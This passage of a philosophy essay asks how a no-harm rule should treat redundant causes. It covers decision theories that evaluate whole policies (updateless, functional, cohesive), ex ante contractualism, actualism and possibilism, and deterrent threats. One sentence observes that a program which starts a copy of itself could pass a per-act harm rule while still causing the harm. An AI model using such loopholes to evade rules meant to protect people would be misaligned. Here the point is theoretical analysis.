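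In its original form, Dai's theory varies the output for only one input. Suppose each controller also receives its own name, so the program could respond differently to "east" and "west". If we change only the response to "east", the west valve still closes and the crop still dies. Unless the program's reasoning links the two responses, the theory is again changing only one thing at a time.

A later version avoids this by choosing the responses to all inputs at once. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out, the program first considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and calculates its expected utility:

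EU(*f*) = sum over all possible outcomes *E* of *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *U*(*E*) is the utility of outcome *E*, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight the program gives to that outcome if it implements mapping *f*. The program picks the best mapping and returns the output it gives for the program's actual input. With two names and two responses there are four mappings, and one leaves both valves open. A no-harm rule for policies needs this later version, because copies will often know which copy they are.

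### Functional and cohesive decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. A different output would also change what her copies do and what an accurate predictor expects of her.

Parfit's hitchhiker is one of the problems where they claim an advantage over both leading theories. A driver who is good at reading people finds a man stranded in the desert, and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. But if he is the sort of man who wouldn't pay, she leaves him in the desert. Under functional decision theory he should pay, because what he would do in town affects what the driver expects in the desert. Ada's rival is like the driver, except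 that his prediction leads him to do harm.

Christopher Meacham reached a similar theory without treating agents as programs. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines a *comprehensive strategy* as a function that gives an act for every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem consists of her current degrees of belief, her utilities and her available acts. His *cohesive decision theory* ranks the strategies by this formula:

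cohesive expected utility of *s* = sum over all worlds *w* of *c*₀(*w* : *s*) × *u*₀(*w*)

The agent's initial utility for a world is *u*₀(*w*), and *c*₀(*w* : *s*) is her initial degree of belief in that world on the supposition that she follows *s*. She performs the act that the best strategy gives for her present problem, which is what she would have wanted to bind herself to from the beginning. She doesn't need to have made any commitment, whereas theories of resolute choice require an agent to carry out a plan she has already adopted.

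Meacham tests his cohesive decision theory on a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, accepting one more can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no single acceptance causes her expulsion under the but-for test, and she gains by accepting each piece. If she reasons this way every time, she eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Cohesive decision theory compares whole strategies, so it lets her stop after, say, a hundred pieces.

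| Theory | What varies | Standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless, original | the program's output on one input | before updating on the input |
| Updateless, later version | the mapping from all inputs to outputs | before receiving any input |
| Functional | the output of the decision function, wherever something computes it | the principle as stated doesn't fix one |
| Cohesive | one agent's strategy for every decision problem | her initial beliefs and utilities |

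Cohesive decision theory has a causal version, in which East's strategy has no effect on West, and an evidential version, in which that strategy is strong evidence of what West will do. Meacham also describes a *global* version that assigns every possible agent a strategy and requires each agent to carry out its part in the best combination. This version would cover both controllers and Parfit's two gunmen, since the man would live if both gunmen held their fire.

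But the global version is a poor model for a no-harm rule. Under it, the officer on the riverbank should attempt a rescue as though the sharpshooters were not going to shoot. Ada would also lose her excuse in the ordinary rival case, because the crop would have lived if neither she nor the rival had touched the valve. But she had no control over the rival, and he wasn't responding to anything about her.

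### If the program had responded differently

The most serious objection to changing a policy is that it isn't clear what we are supposing. A program with fixed code and a fixed input has only one mathematically possible output. If S returns "close" on this morning's reading, supposing that the same program returned "open" is like supposing that 7 is even. No possible world contains such a program, so there is no closest one to consider. Philosophers call such conditionals logical counterfactuals, and there is no agreed account of when they are true.

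Dai assumes that the program has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" which somehow forms beliefs about the consequences of each output, and he calls the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem. The subroutine gives the program some way to deliberate, because the program doesn't yet know what it will return. A judge is in a worse position because he already knows that S returned "close", so he can't treat its output as unsettled.

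If the controllers are exact copies, the judge can avoid the problem by supposing that the water authority had installed a slightly different program, rather than that S had responded differently. Both controllers would then run a program that leaves the valve open at this reading. This is an ordinary supposition about what somebody might have done.

This won't work if two companies independently wrote programs that are logically equivalent, because no single change at the source would alter both. If we change the program in East, West still closes its valve, and each company can say that the other's program would have killed the crop anyway. On Dai's view, the two outputs are logically connected and change together, but that claim needs an account of logical counterfactuals. Programs that agree on most but not all readings are harder cases still, as are two engineers who learned the same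 habits from the same teacher. It seems safest to use the policy test only where the responses have a common source or where one party is predicting the other.

Another possibility is to rely on what agents believe about each other. The technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory* (the word refers to reasoning about one's own place in the world, not to the company) discusses "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one's own decision relates to other agents' decisions, and which are true if the agents believe them. If both controllers assume that they will decide alike, they can choose to leave both valves open. But a no-harm rule shouldn't depend on such beliefs, because an agent could then regain its excuse by assuming that its copy will close its valve regardless.

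### Why follow a policy once the facts are in?

Other critics accept that we can make these comparisons but deny that they show which choice is rational. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in the first of two boxes if she expects the agent to take only that box. The second box always contains $1,000. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay from 2018, argues that the agent should take both boxes, because this is certain to yield $1,000 more than taking only the first. Most people who reason this way find the first box empty, but the essay treats this as a case where the predictor rewards irrational people.

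Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of their theory end up richer, and they count this in its favour. The two sides cannot easily persuade each other, because they disagree about whether good results make a pattern of behaviour rational. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a compromise in which the same recommendations are explained by a separate consideration, such as cooperation with one's past self, instead of by a theory of rational choice. A no-harm rule is already separate from a theory of rational choice, because it is a moral constraint on what Ada may do to the farmer. We can therefore compare her policies without first deciding which box she should take.

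Several people raised a related complaint with Meacham, asking why an agent should act on her initial beliefs when she has better ones now. He replies that if "reasonable" just means whatever the standard theory prescribes, the complaint assumes what it is meant to prove. He also points out that the strategy takes account of what she has learned, because it prescribes different acts for different beliefs. Choosing the initial beliefs is awkward because her actual first beliefs seem arbitrary, so he prefers the beliefs she ought to have had with no evidence.

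He admits that his theory also has a counterintuitive consequence. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. Similarly, Ada might set a timer with an off switch because her best strategy is to disarm it in the morning, even though she expects to leave it running. This is a good reason to judge Ada by the policy she actually has, not by the best one she could have followed after setting the timer. A judge should compare her actual policy with one that leaves the farmer's water alone.

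### Choosing a policy and judging a policy

None of these theories specifies an agent's goals. If a program's goal were to kill the crop, then under updateless decision theory it should close both valves. We therefore need to separate the level at which an agent chooses from the level at which the no-harm rule applies.

Suppose Ada wants the crop to die but obeys a rule that applies the but-for test to each of her acts. If she chooses one act at a time, setting the timer is a but-for cause of the loss, so she may not set it.

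Suppose she chooses a whole policy, and the rule applies to each act she performs, with the rest of the policy held fixed. She chooses to set the timer at time 1 and to shut the valve at time 2 *whether or not the timer is running*. Each act then passes, because the other would have killed the crop without it. Under this policy she would break the rule if she reached time 2 without a timer running, but she never will. A law-abiding Ada can therefore get the same excuse as the determined Ada by choosing a policy.

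| | Rule applies to single acts | Rule applies to the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses single acts | She may not set the timer, but may use any backup that she finds or that a copy supplies. | She may not carry out the two acts, but if she sets the timer without looking ahead, nothing she does at time 2 can undo the breach. |
| Agent chooses whole policies | She can pick a policy in which each act makes the other redundant. Every act passes and the crop dies. | She must reject that policy, because the crop lives if she follows one that does neither. |

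Choosing policies therefore doesn't close the loophole and can make it easier to use. An agent who chooses policies can settle her later conduct in advance and use it to excuse her earlier conduct. She doesn't have to worry, as an agent who chooses single acts does, that she will obey the rule later.

Applying the rule on single acts to situations that never arise as well would rule out Ada's policy, but not the two controllers. Ada's policy would have to leave the valve alone when there is no timer, so setting the timer would again be a but-for cause and the policy would fail. But a policy of closing only when the other copy is also about to close passes in every situation, because neither closure ever makes a difference. A program that could start a second copy of itself could therefore pass without using a timer.

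This argument assumes that the rule uses an ordinary causal comparison, which changes one controller's response and leaves the other's unchanged. If the program used Dai's kind of comparison both to choose what to do and to apply the rule, changing one response would change both. The rule would then in effect apply to the policy.

### A lottery that makes everyone safer

Under updateless and cohesive decision theory, an agent judges a policy from the perspective she had before learning how things turned out. That may be reasonable when she is the only person affected. In Counterfactual Mugging, for example, the agent who pays $100 loses her own money. It is much less clear that the approach is reasonable when somebody else bears the loss.

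Suppose each resident of a town of 1,000 people has a 1% chance of dying from a disease. The town's doctors could choose one resident at random, kill him, and use his body to make a medicine that saves everyone else. This policy cuts each resident's risk of death from 1% to 0.1%. Before the draw, it harms no one in expectation compared with doing nothing, and it benefits every resident. Yet it requires the doctors to kill someone who would very probably have lived, which a no-harm rule for single acts would forbid.

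Moral philosophers know this problem from the debate about *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes two views of when they object. On the *ex ante* view, they object to the prospects a principle gives them before anyone adopts it, so they discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. On the *ex post* view, they object to what living under the principle actually does to them. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to allow a rule that forces a few randomly chosen people into painful and dangerous medical experiments.

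*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view. Its main example is a choice between two vaccines, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) works through with numbers. A virus will kill a million children if we do nothing. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, then vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99.

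If there were only one child, we would choose vaccine 2 for her. Frick argues that the same reason applies to each of the million children, so we can justify vaccine 2 to every child, including those who die. Most people would choose vaccine 2, but on the ex post view we seem to have to choose vaccine 1, because about a thousand children will die if we choose vaccine 2, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one whose leg is paralysed.

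The vaccines are an easy case, however, for a no-harm rule that uses inaction as its baseline. Any child whom vaccine 2 fails to save would have died of the virus anyway, so the vaccine didn't harm her. But the man who loses the town's lottery had a 99% chance of surviving. Such a rule can therefore permit vaccine 2 without permitting the lottery, even if it judges policies ex post.

### Frick's decomposition test

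Frick answers the problem of the medical experiments with what he calls a *decomposition test*. As Suikkanen explains it, the test applies to a principle that governs an activity with several stages of voluntary action. For the principle to be one that nobody can reasonably reject, the voluntary acts at every stage must be justifiable to each person *at the time of those acts*. Someone might still be able to reasonably reject a principle that passes the test.

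Before the draw, the doctors can tell each resident that the lottery reduces his risk. They can't say this to the man who lost after the draw, because he has a 99% chance of living if they stop and will certainly die if they go on. The lottery therefore fails at the second stage, even though it looked good at the first.

The decomposition test finds wrongs in single stages that we would miss if we looked only at the overall result, just as a test of Ada's whole plan finds a harm that we would miss if we looked only at each act. We seem to need both kinds of test, because the decomposition test alone might let Ada build her timer in small steps, if each step imposes a risk small enough to justify at the time, and a test of policies from the prior standpoint alone permits the lottery.

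The decomposition test also has trouble with plans that move the unjustifiable stage into a device, much as Ada did with her timer. Suppose the doctors build a machine that draws a name and kills that person immediately. Their only voluntary act is to switch it on, and at that moment they can still tell every resident that his risk is about to fall. Using the machine therefore seems to pass the test as Suikkanen states it. To prevent this, the test would have to count the killing as something the doctors do even when a machine carries it out.

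### Victims nobody can identify yet

The ex ante view also gives weight to what the agent happens not to know. In an example from Rüger, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He can fire at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the 25 made of heavy glass, leaving those hostages with minor but permanent disfigurements that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. You must choose which he does, or he will kill all 26. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain fires at that box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On Frick's view, you should now let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

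Rüger finds it hard to believe that painting the boxes could make this difference. The example is particularly worrying for a no-harm rule, because agents can often arrange not to know things, and a rule that accepted this would encourage them to do it. The doctors in the town could draw a name, seal it in an envelope without reading it, and have the machine open it, and they could still say that the policy was in everyone's interest.

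Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a version of the ex ante view that avoids this. He asks whether the act is certain to harm a particular person, even if nobody can name him. In one case, dust released over California would kill the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition. That resident faces certain death, so his complaint counts in full. In another, an indeterministic roulette wheel would pick the victim from forty million Californians. Before the wheel spins, it isn't yet determined whom it will kill, so everyone has only a tiny complaint about a tiny risk. On this view, the sealed envelope wouldn't help the doctors, but a truly random machine still might.

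The random machine would also be wrong on the ex post view, since we know that somebody will die and can consider his complaint in advance. But it is hard to state this view for cases where we don't know how many people will die. Steuwer compares the wheel with a gas that has a one in forty million chance of killing every Californian and otherwise kills nobody. Both amount to one expected death and expose each resident to the same risk. But the gas will probably kill nobody, so even on the ex post view there are only tiny complaints against it. To treat the two cases alike, we would have to add up those complaints, which contractualists want to avoid because enough small complaints could then outweigh one person's agony.

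Suikkanen proposes letting people object ex post both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they lived under. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith still has a complaint, though a much weaker one than if he had died. By the same reasoning, the farmer would have some complaint against Ada if she was ready to shut his valve over an insult, even if he never insulted her. But that complaint would be about risk, which a rule against causing harm could leave to some other part of morality.

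As in the irrigation case with probabilities, a no-harm rule might use people's prospects beforehand to decide what an agent may do, and the harm that actually results to decide who gets compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of risky but useful practices should be compensated for the harm they suffer. If all that matters is whether everyone's prospects were good beforehand, the victims have no complaint. But a water authority that was right to run a risky irrigation scheme may still owe compensation to the farmer whose field dried out.

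## When a plan and one of its acts receive different verdicts

A judge who tests whole plans as well as single acts will sometimes get different answers. Ada's plan kills the crop, but once a perfectly reliable timer is running, shutting the valve by hand seems to do the farmer no harm. A good plan can also contain an act that would be plainly wrong on its own, such as cutting a person open.

### What Ada can still do at time 2

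Suppose Ada has set the timer but stops to think before she touches the valve. The crop is worth 100 to the farmer, and the timer has an off switch. If she told the farmer about the timer, he would fill his tanks before time 3 and save part of the crop.

| What Ada does at time 2 | What happens next | Crop's value |
|---|---|---|
| shuts the valve by hand | the water stops at once | 0 |
| leaves everything as it is | the timer stops the water at time 3 | 0 |
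| warns the farmer | he fills his tanks before time 3 | 60 |
| disarms the timer | the water keeps running | 100 |

In her excuse, she compares only the first two rows. Shutting the valve leaves the farmer 60 worse off than warning him would, and 100 worse off than disarming the timer would.

Ada might reply that she would never have done either of those things, and that if she hadn't shut the valve, she would have gone home. That may be true, but she is treating "not shutting the valve" as one option when it covers three. Philosophers call this the lumping problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with someone who could go to work, gamble at home, or kill someone at home, and who would kill if he didn't gamble. If we compare gambling only with not gambling, it seems he ought to gamble, even though he could have gone to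 work.

In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter distinguish evaluating options from choosing which options to evaluate. They think the right set of options depends on the question. A no-harm rule is meant to protect the farmer from Ada, so the set should include everything she could do at time 2 to spare him. We can then reject the excuse without examining her plan.

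### If nothing can save the crop

Now suppose the timer has no off switch and Ada can't reach the farmer. He ends up with nothing whether she shuts the valve or goes home. Is it still wrong to shut it?

We can't answer this by pointing out that her plan was forbidden. Setting the timer and then going home is a forbidden plan too, because the crop dies and would have lived if she had done nothing. If shutting the valve is wrong because it completes a forbidden plan, going home is wrong for the same reason, and she has no permissible option left.

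We could also condemn her for shutting the valve on two other grounds. On the Halpern-Pearl definition, her hand causes the loss and the timer doesn't. On Hruschka's view, she may not appeal to a timer that she set herself. But neither ground is a good guide to what she should do at time 2. If the timer were the brine timer, a judge who ignored it would tell her to leave the valve open, and the farmer would lose his soil as well as his crop.

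Michael McKinsey's theory of levels of obligation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is more helpful here. Ben has three buttons in front of him. The first kills one person, the second two, and the third three. His primary obligation is to press none of them. If he won't do that, he has a secondary obligation to press the first, and if he won't do that either, he has a third-level obligation to press the second. If he presses the third button, he violates all three obligations.

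We can extend this idea to Ada, although her choices come one after another. Her primary obligation was not to set the timer. Once she has violated it, she should do the best she still can for the farmer, which means shutting the valve if she set the brine timer. If she set the plain timer, she can do nothing more for him, so shutting the valve does him no further harm. She may still be acting out of spite, and she is responsible for the whole loss because of what she did at time 1.

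In practice, she could rarely be so sure that the crop was lost. If the timer works nine times out of ten, or a neighbour might notice it in the next hour, she has a reason to leave the valve alone.

### Taking one's own failings as given

Ada's claim that she would never have disarmed the timer raises the more general question of whether we should take someone's future misconduct as given when we decide what she ought to do now. *Actualists* say we should, if she would in fact act that way. *Possibilists* say we should consider what she could do, whether or not she would do it.

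The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who is asked to write a review and could write it, but wouldn't if he accepted. In *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, Nair ranks accepting and writing best, declining second, and accepting without writing worst. Actualists think Procrastinate ought to decline because accepting would lead to the worst outcome, while possibilists think he ought to accept because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. They can agree about what he could do and what he would do, but still disagree about which of these facts matter to whether he ought to accept.

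The two views give Ada different instructions at time 1:

| Ada's situation | Actualism | Possibilism |
|---|---|---|
| The timer has no off switch, and she would shut the valve with or without it. | Setting the timer makes no difference, so there is no objection to it. | She should do neither, so she should not set the timer. |
| Testing the timer overnight would protect next year's crop, but she would fail to disarm it in the morning. | She should not set it. | She should set it and then disarm it. |
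| If she doesn't dry out one farm today, she will freely dry out ten tomorrow. | She should dry out one today. | She should dry out none. |

In the first row, the determined Ada has her old excuse under actualism. The third row is adapted from a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a murderer will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. Actualists have to say that he should kill one now. As with Bobby Knight, his act looks good because he is disposed to do worse. Jackson and Pargetter can add that the killing would violate a further obligation to kill nobody at either time.

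But actualism seems right about the second row. Suppose a student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper and will commit suicide if Procrastinate accepts and then doesn't read it. Possibilists still say that Procrastinate ought to accept, which strengthens the objection to their view. They usually reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and do the work, but also a conditional obligation to decline if he won't do it. They can also distinguish what is true from what is useful to say. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right.

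Possibilism can also be too lenient with people who know their own weaknesses. Apathetic Andy could give money to charity tomorrow whatever he does tonight, but he would do it only if he spent tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer instead of playing video games. Possibilists have to say that he may play, because he could still give tomorrow. By the same reasoning, Ada needn't give a colleague the key to the valve tonight, even if she knows that she will lose her temper in the morning.

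A no-harm rule can combine these views by counting Ada's expected misconduct against an act but never in its favour. Under this rule, she may not set the timer for a test if she would leave it running, and the fact that she would otherwise dry out ten farms doesn't permit her to dry out one.

Under a rule like this, Ada can still avoid doing wrong by testing the timer and then disarming it. Similarly, Jackson and Pargetter think that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and write the review. Their explanation, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write it. If he did say yes and write it, that reason would disappear, and he would have done everything he ought.

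All three versions of actualism that Nair examines have to reject what Nair calls *inheritance*, the principle that anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it requires. Two of them, for example, imply that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review but not that he ought to accept. Nair finds inheritance plausible and counts its rejection against these views. A no-harm rule seems to have a smaller drawback of this kind. It implies that Ada may test the timer and disarm it, but may not start the test if she won't finish it. Similarly, we say that someone may borrow money and repay it, but may not borrow it if they won't repay it.

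All of this assumes there is a fact about what Ada would do. The article *Probabilism* develops an alternative to both views, one that treats the future as open. One natural way to apply that idea to Ada is to ask how likely she is to disarm the timer. If the test is worth 5 to the farmer and the crop is worth 100, she should run the test only if she is at least 95% likely to disarm the timer.

### Why surgery is permissible

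Suppose a patient's life will be worth 30 to him without an operation, 90 with one, and 0 if the surgeon opens him up and stops. The incision harms him by 30 if we assume that the surgeon does nothing afterwards, but benefits him by 60 if we include the rest of the operation. As when Ada shut the valve to change a washer, we have to judge the act together with what the agent *would* do next, so a surgeon who is going to leave halfway through should not start.

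In some plans, an act that looked worthwhile at the beginning no longer helps anybody when the time comes to perform it. Surgery is different because at every stage, starting before the incision, the patient is better off if the surgeon goes ahead with the rest of the operation than if she stops. So surgery doesn't show that any act is acceptable if it belongs to a good plan.

### From a threat to a shooting

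Deterrent threats are plans of this kind. Finkelstein and Katz compare them with contrived defences, because in both cases the verdict on the plan seems to conflict with the verdict on one of its acts. They start from the ordinary legal rule that an owner may not kill a thief merely to protect property. They then construct an argument that seems to lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. The owner may *threaten* to shoot a thief who is carrying off his television. Threatening to use deadly force is not the same as using it, and an effective threat makes violence less likely. This seems to hold even if he means what he says.
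2. If he may make a sincere threat, he may make it credible by installing a *spring gun*, which fires automatically at anyone who takes the television.
3. If the spring gun may shoot the thief, it is hard to see why the owner may not do the same thing *by hand*.

They call this the *bootstrapping* argument and suggest that we may have to accept its conclusion when the threat is part of a justified plan. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, had already used the example of a military commander to argue that carrying out a threat can become permissible once the threat has failed.

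Much depends on the second step, which Finkelstein and Katz support with an argument from Larry Alexander. An owner hides his valuables on a mountain top, in a cave with wild animals, or in a hole full of snakes. A thief calls to say that he will get them or die trying. The owner has no duty to move the valuables somewhere safer for the thief. Alexander concludes that the owner may also use a spring gun, provided he warns potential thieves.

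The comparison with the mountain isn't very close. The owner didn't make the mountain dangerous, and its height would protect his valuables even if nobody could die there. A spring gun protects valuables only by shooting people or making them afraid of being shot. The snakes are more like the spring gun, at least if the owner put them in the hole, but then it is less obvious that he may leave them there for a thief he knows is coming.

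The third step also faces a natural objection. An owner who installs a spring gun has one act to justify, and he can point to the thefts it will probably deter. An owner who threatens to shoot thieves himself must also justify the shooting, which comes after the threat has failed. The shot can no longer deter this thief, and few people think thieves deserve to die. Finkelstein and Katz reply that a determined owner can make himself almost as automatic as a spring gun by refusing to reconsider. They find it implausible that morality should treat the two cases differently.

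The main alternative is the *backward induction view*, which judges the last act first. On this view, if shooting the thief would be wrong, so is sincerely threatening to shoot him. Some philosophers took this position on nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. The law of attempts may support it, since the owner conditionally intends to kill and has taken a step towards doing so by showing his gun. But Finkelstein and Katz doubt that a conditional intention is equivalent to an ordinary one. They also think that a very effective threat is hardly a step towards killing anyone, and compare it to arming the police, which is an accepted risk.

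They limit their conclusion by requiring that the interest protected justify the whole package of threat and follow-through, so nobody may threaten a nuclear strike to keep trespassers off a lawn. They criticise Alexander for supposing that fair warning is enough.

The limit is sensible, but it may be weaker than it sounds. When we judge the package in advance, we weight the harm by the chance that the threat fails. If carrying out the threat would kill one person, and the threat fails once in a thousand times, the expected harm of each threat is a thousandth of a death. A terrible enough threat might fail so rarely that the package passes no matter how much harm carrying it out would do. We may therefore have to judge a nuclear strike on a trespasser as a separate act in order to rule it out.

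### Would a resolute owner shoot?

Finkelstein and Katz appeal to the theory of *resolute choice*, which philosophers associate with Edward McClennen and David Gauthier. A resolute agent carries out a good plan even if another option looks better when the time comes. This can be rational when she benefits from being able to commit in advance.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates this with a puzzle devised by Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar who is very good at detecting people's intentions will pay you a million dollars tonight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that will make you ill for a day. By morning you will already have the money, so drinking the toxin will only make you ill. But if you know that you won't drink it, you can't intend tonight to do so. Gauthier thinks that a rational person would form the intention and drink the toxin, since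 she would be better off with the money and the illness than with neither.

Gauthier adds the condition that carrying out a commitment is rational only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Failed threats normally violate this condition. Suppose two neighbours maintain a lane together, and one proposes to stop. The other threatens to let the lane fall apart, but the first stops anyway. If the second neighbour carries out his threat, he has a ruined lane. If he had never made it, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. So he shouldn't carry it out, and if he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence as rational, and he concedes that this defence was mistaken if his new account is correct.

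But Gauthier makes an exception for *policies* of making threats. A firm may have a policy of starting a price war whenever a competitor undercuts it. One price war may cost more than it brings in, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. If so, Gauthier thinks it is rational to retaliate.

Resolute choice therefore gives the bootstrapping argument less support than it seems to. On Gauthier's account, an owner who has made a single threat has no reason to shoot, so a machine that shoots for him does something he would have no reason to do himself. An owner who has deterred thieves for years with a general policy may have a reason to shoot. Even then, Gauthier asks only whether a commitment makes the agent's own life go better, and explicitly leaves morality aside. In the toxin puzzle, the person who gains the money is also the one who gets ill, whereas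 the owner's shooting harms the thief.

### Requiring the plan and each act to pass

Finkelstein and Katz conclude that the verdict on a plan should determine the verdict on its parts, whether the plan is good or bad. Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, objects that the same killing can belong to both kinds of plan. In one of his cases, A threatens to kill B if B steals A's property. A expects the threat to deter B, but hopes it will provoke B into attacking, so that A can kill him in self-defence. B steals the property and attacks, and A kills him. The killing seems permissible as part of a deterrent plan but impermissible as part of a contrived defence.

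Finkelstein and Katz could reply that A has only one plan and that his wicked aim makes it a bad one. But they would then need to explain how to judge a plan with several aims. It is simpler to treat each test as a veto:

- *Plan test.* When the agent begins, carrying out the plan must not leave anyone else worse off in prospect than if she carried out no part of it.
- *Act test.* When she comes to each act in the plan, performing it and then doing what she would do next must not leave anyone else worse off in prospect than if she stopped there.

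Suppose that without a threat, the owner would wrestle with the thief, who would have a 2% chance of dying. A sincere threat scares off 99 thieves out of 100, and the owner shoots and kills the other one. The threat halves a thief's risk of death, so the plan passes its test. But when the owner is about to shoot, the thief will live if the owner holds his fire and die if he doesn't, so the shot fails the act test.

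| Case | Plan test | Act test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's perfect timer, then her hand | fails | her hand passes | forbidden from the start |
| surgery | passes | every step passes | permitted |
| bluffing to scare off a thief | passes | passes | permitted |
| sincere threat, then a shot by hand | passes | the shot fails | the owner may not shoot |
| shutting the valve before a rival can | passes | passes | permitted |

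The last row shows that this rule still permits people to use backups they merely found, as the loan shark did.

The spring gun is a harder case because installing it reduces each thief's risk, and the owner performs no later act for us to test. The remedy is to count what the device does as something the owner does, so that its shot must also pass the act test. Frick's decomposition test needed the same remedy for the lottery machine. But we can then no longer use the permissibility of the automatic device to argue that shooting by hand is permissible, since the device's shot is no longer permitted either.

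### Why a good plan doesn't excuse a bad act

Under this rule, a bad plan is enough to condemn Ada, but a good plan isn't enough to excuse the owner. This asymmetry comes partly from how prohibitions work, so it is less arbitrary than it may look. For example, a driver must be sober and must also keep to the speed limit, so she may not speed just because she is sober.

A deeper reason is that the two tests are the same for a plan's first act, because stopping before it means carrying out no part of the plan. So each time the agent acts, we are asking the same question, whether anyone would be better off if she stopped now. The farmer would be better off if Ada stopped at time 1, and the thief would be better off if the owner stopped just before the shot. Ada can't answer the farmer by saying that it was too late to save his crop an hour later, and the owner can't answer the thief by saying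 that the threat was a good idea an hour earlier.

The owner might insist that he was protecting thieves too, because his policy halved their risk. The thief can accept this and still point out that shooting him now won't make anyone safer. If the shot would protect other people by showing future thieves that the owner is serious, the owner is using this man's death for their benefit, which a no-harm rule exists largely to prevent.

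### Acceptable plans that the rule forbids

An agent who follows the rule can't sincerely threaten to do what it forbids. She can bluff, but her bluffs won't work on anyone who knows that she follows the rule. This drawback may be tolerable when the worst result is a stolen television. It is harder to accept when a country could prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely threatening a retaliation that would kill millions of civilians and save nobody.

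The rule would also forbid most punishment if we applied it without exceptions. By the time a court sentences a burglar, the threat of punishment has failed to deter him, and he would be better off if the judge let him go. We can make an exception for deserved punishment, just as a no-harm rule needs one for self-defence. But that exception depends on what the burglar did, not on how useful the threat was, so it doesn't allow a harsher punishment just because someone announced it in advance.

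Agreements to share a risk can also produce different verdicts. Suppose that in a drought, Ada's pipe can't supply two farmers properly. If she divides the water, each crop will be worth 20. If she gives it all to one farmer, his crop will be worth 100 and the other's nothing. The farmers ask her to toss a coin. Before the toss, each farmer's expected crop value is 50 instead of 20, so the plan passes. But once the coin has landed, shutting the loser's valve reduces his crop's value from 20 to 0, so the act test forbids it.

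That seems wrong if both farmers freely agreed. A no-harm rule should let people give up its protection in advance, at least when the agreement is fair and they understand the risk. (On Gauthier's account, a selfish loser would have no reason to honour an agreement about a single toss, since he would have done better without it, but he might have a reason to honour one that covered many droughts.) The thief never agreed to the owner's plan. If Ada had tossed the coin without asking the loser, he would not have agreed to her plan either, even though his prospects would have been just as good.

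### One person's loss and another's gain

When the coin lands, the winner gains 80 and the loser loses 20. If gains to one person could make up for losses to another, Ada could pick one farmer and send him all the water, without the coin or the farmers' agreement. A no-harm rule forbids this, just as it forbids an engineer to dry out one field to irrigate two others. Putting the loss and the gain in the same plan shouldn't change this, because Ada could put almost any two acts in one plan.

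But gains and losses to the *same* person do have to offset each other, or surgery would be impossible. We can therefore add up the effects of a plan separately for each person *i*:

harm to *i* = max(0, *i*'s prospects without the plan − *i*'s prospects with the plan)

The plan passes only if this number is zero for everyone else it affects, or for everyone who hasn't agreed to take the risk. Suppose Ada sets a timer on the east farm and then disarms it, and also sends some of the west farm's water to the north farm:

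| Farm | Without the plan | While the timer is running | At the end | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| east | 80 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| west | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| north | 80 | 80 | 140 | 0 |
| total | 240 | 168 | 280 | |

The farmers gain 40 between them, but the plan fails because the west farmer loses 20. The east farmer has no lasting loss, so the plan as a whole doesn't harm him. (Setting his timer passes the act test only if Ada would in fact disarm it.)

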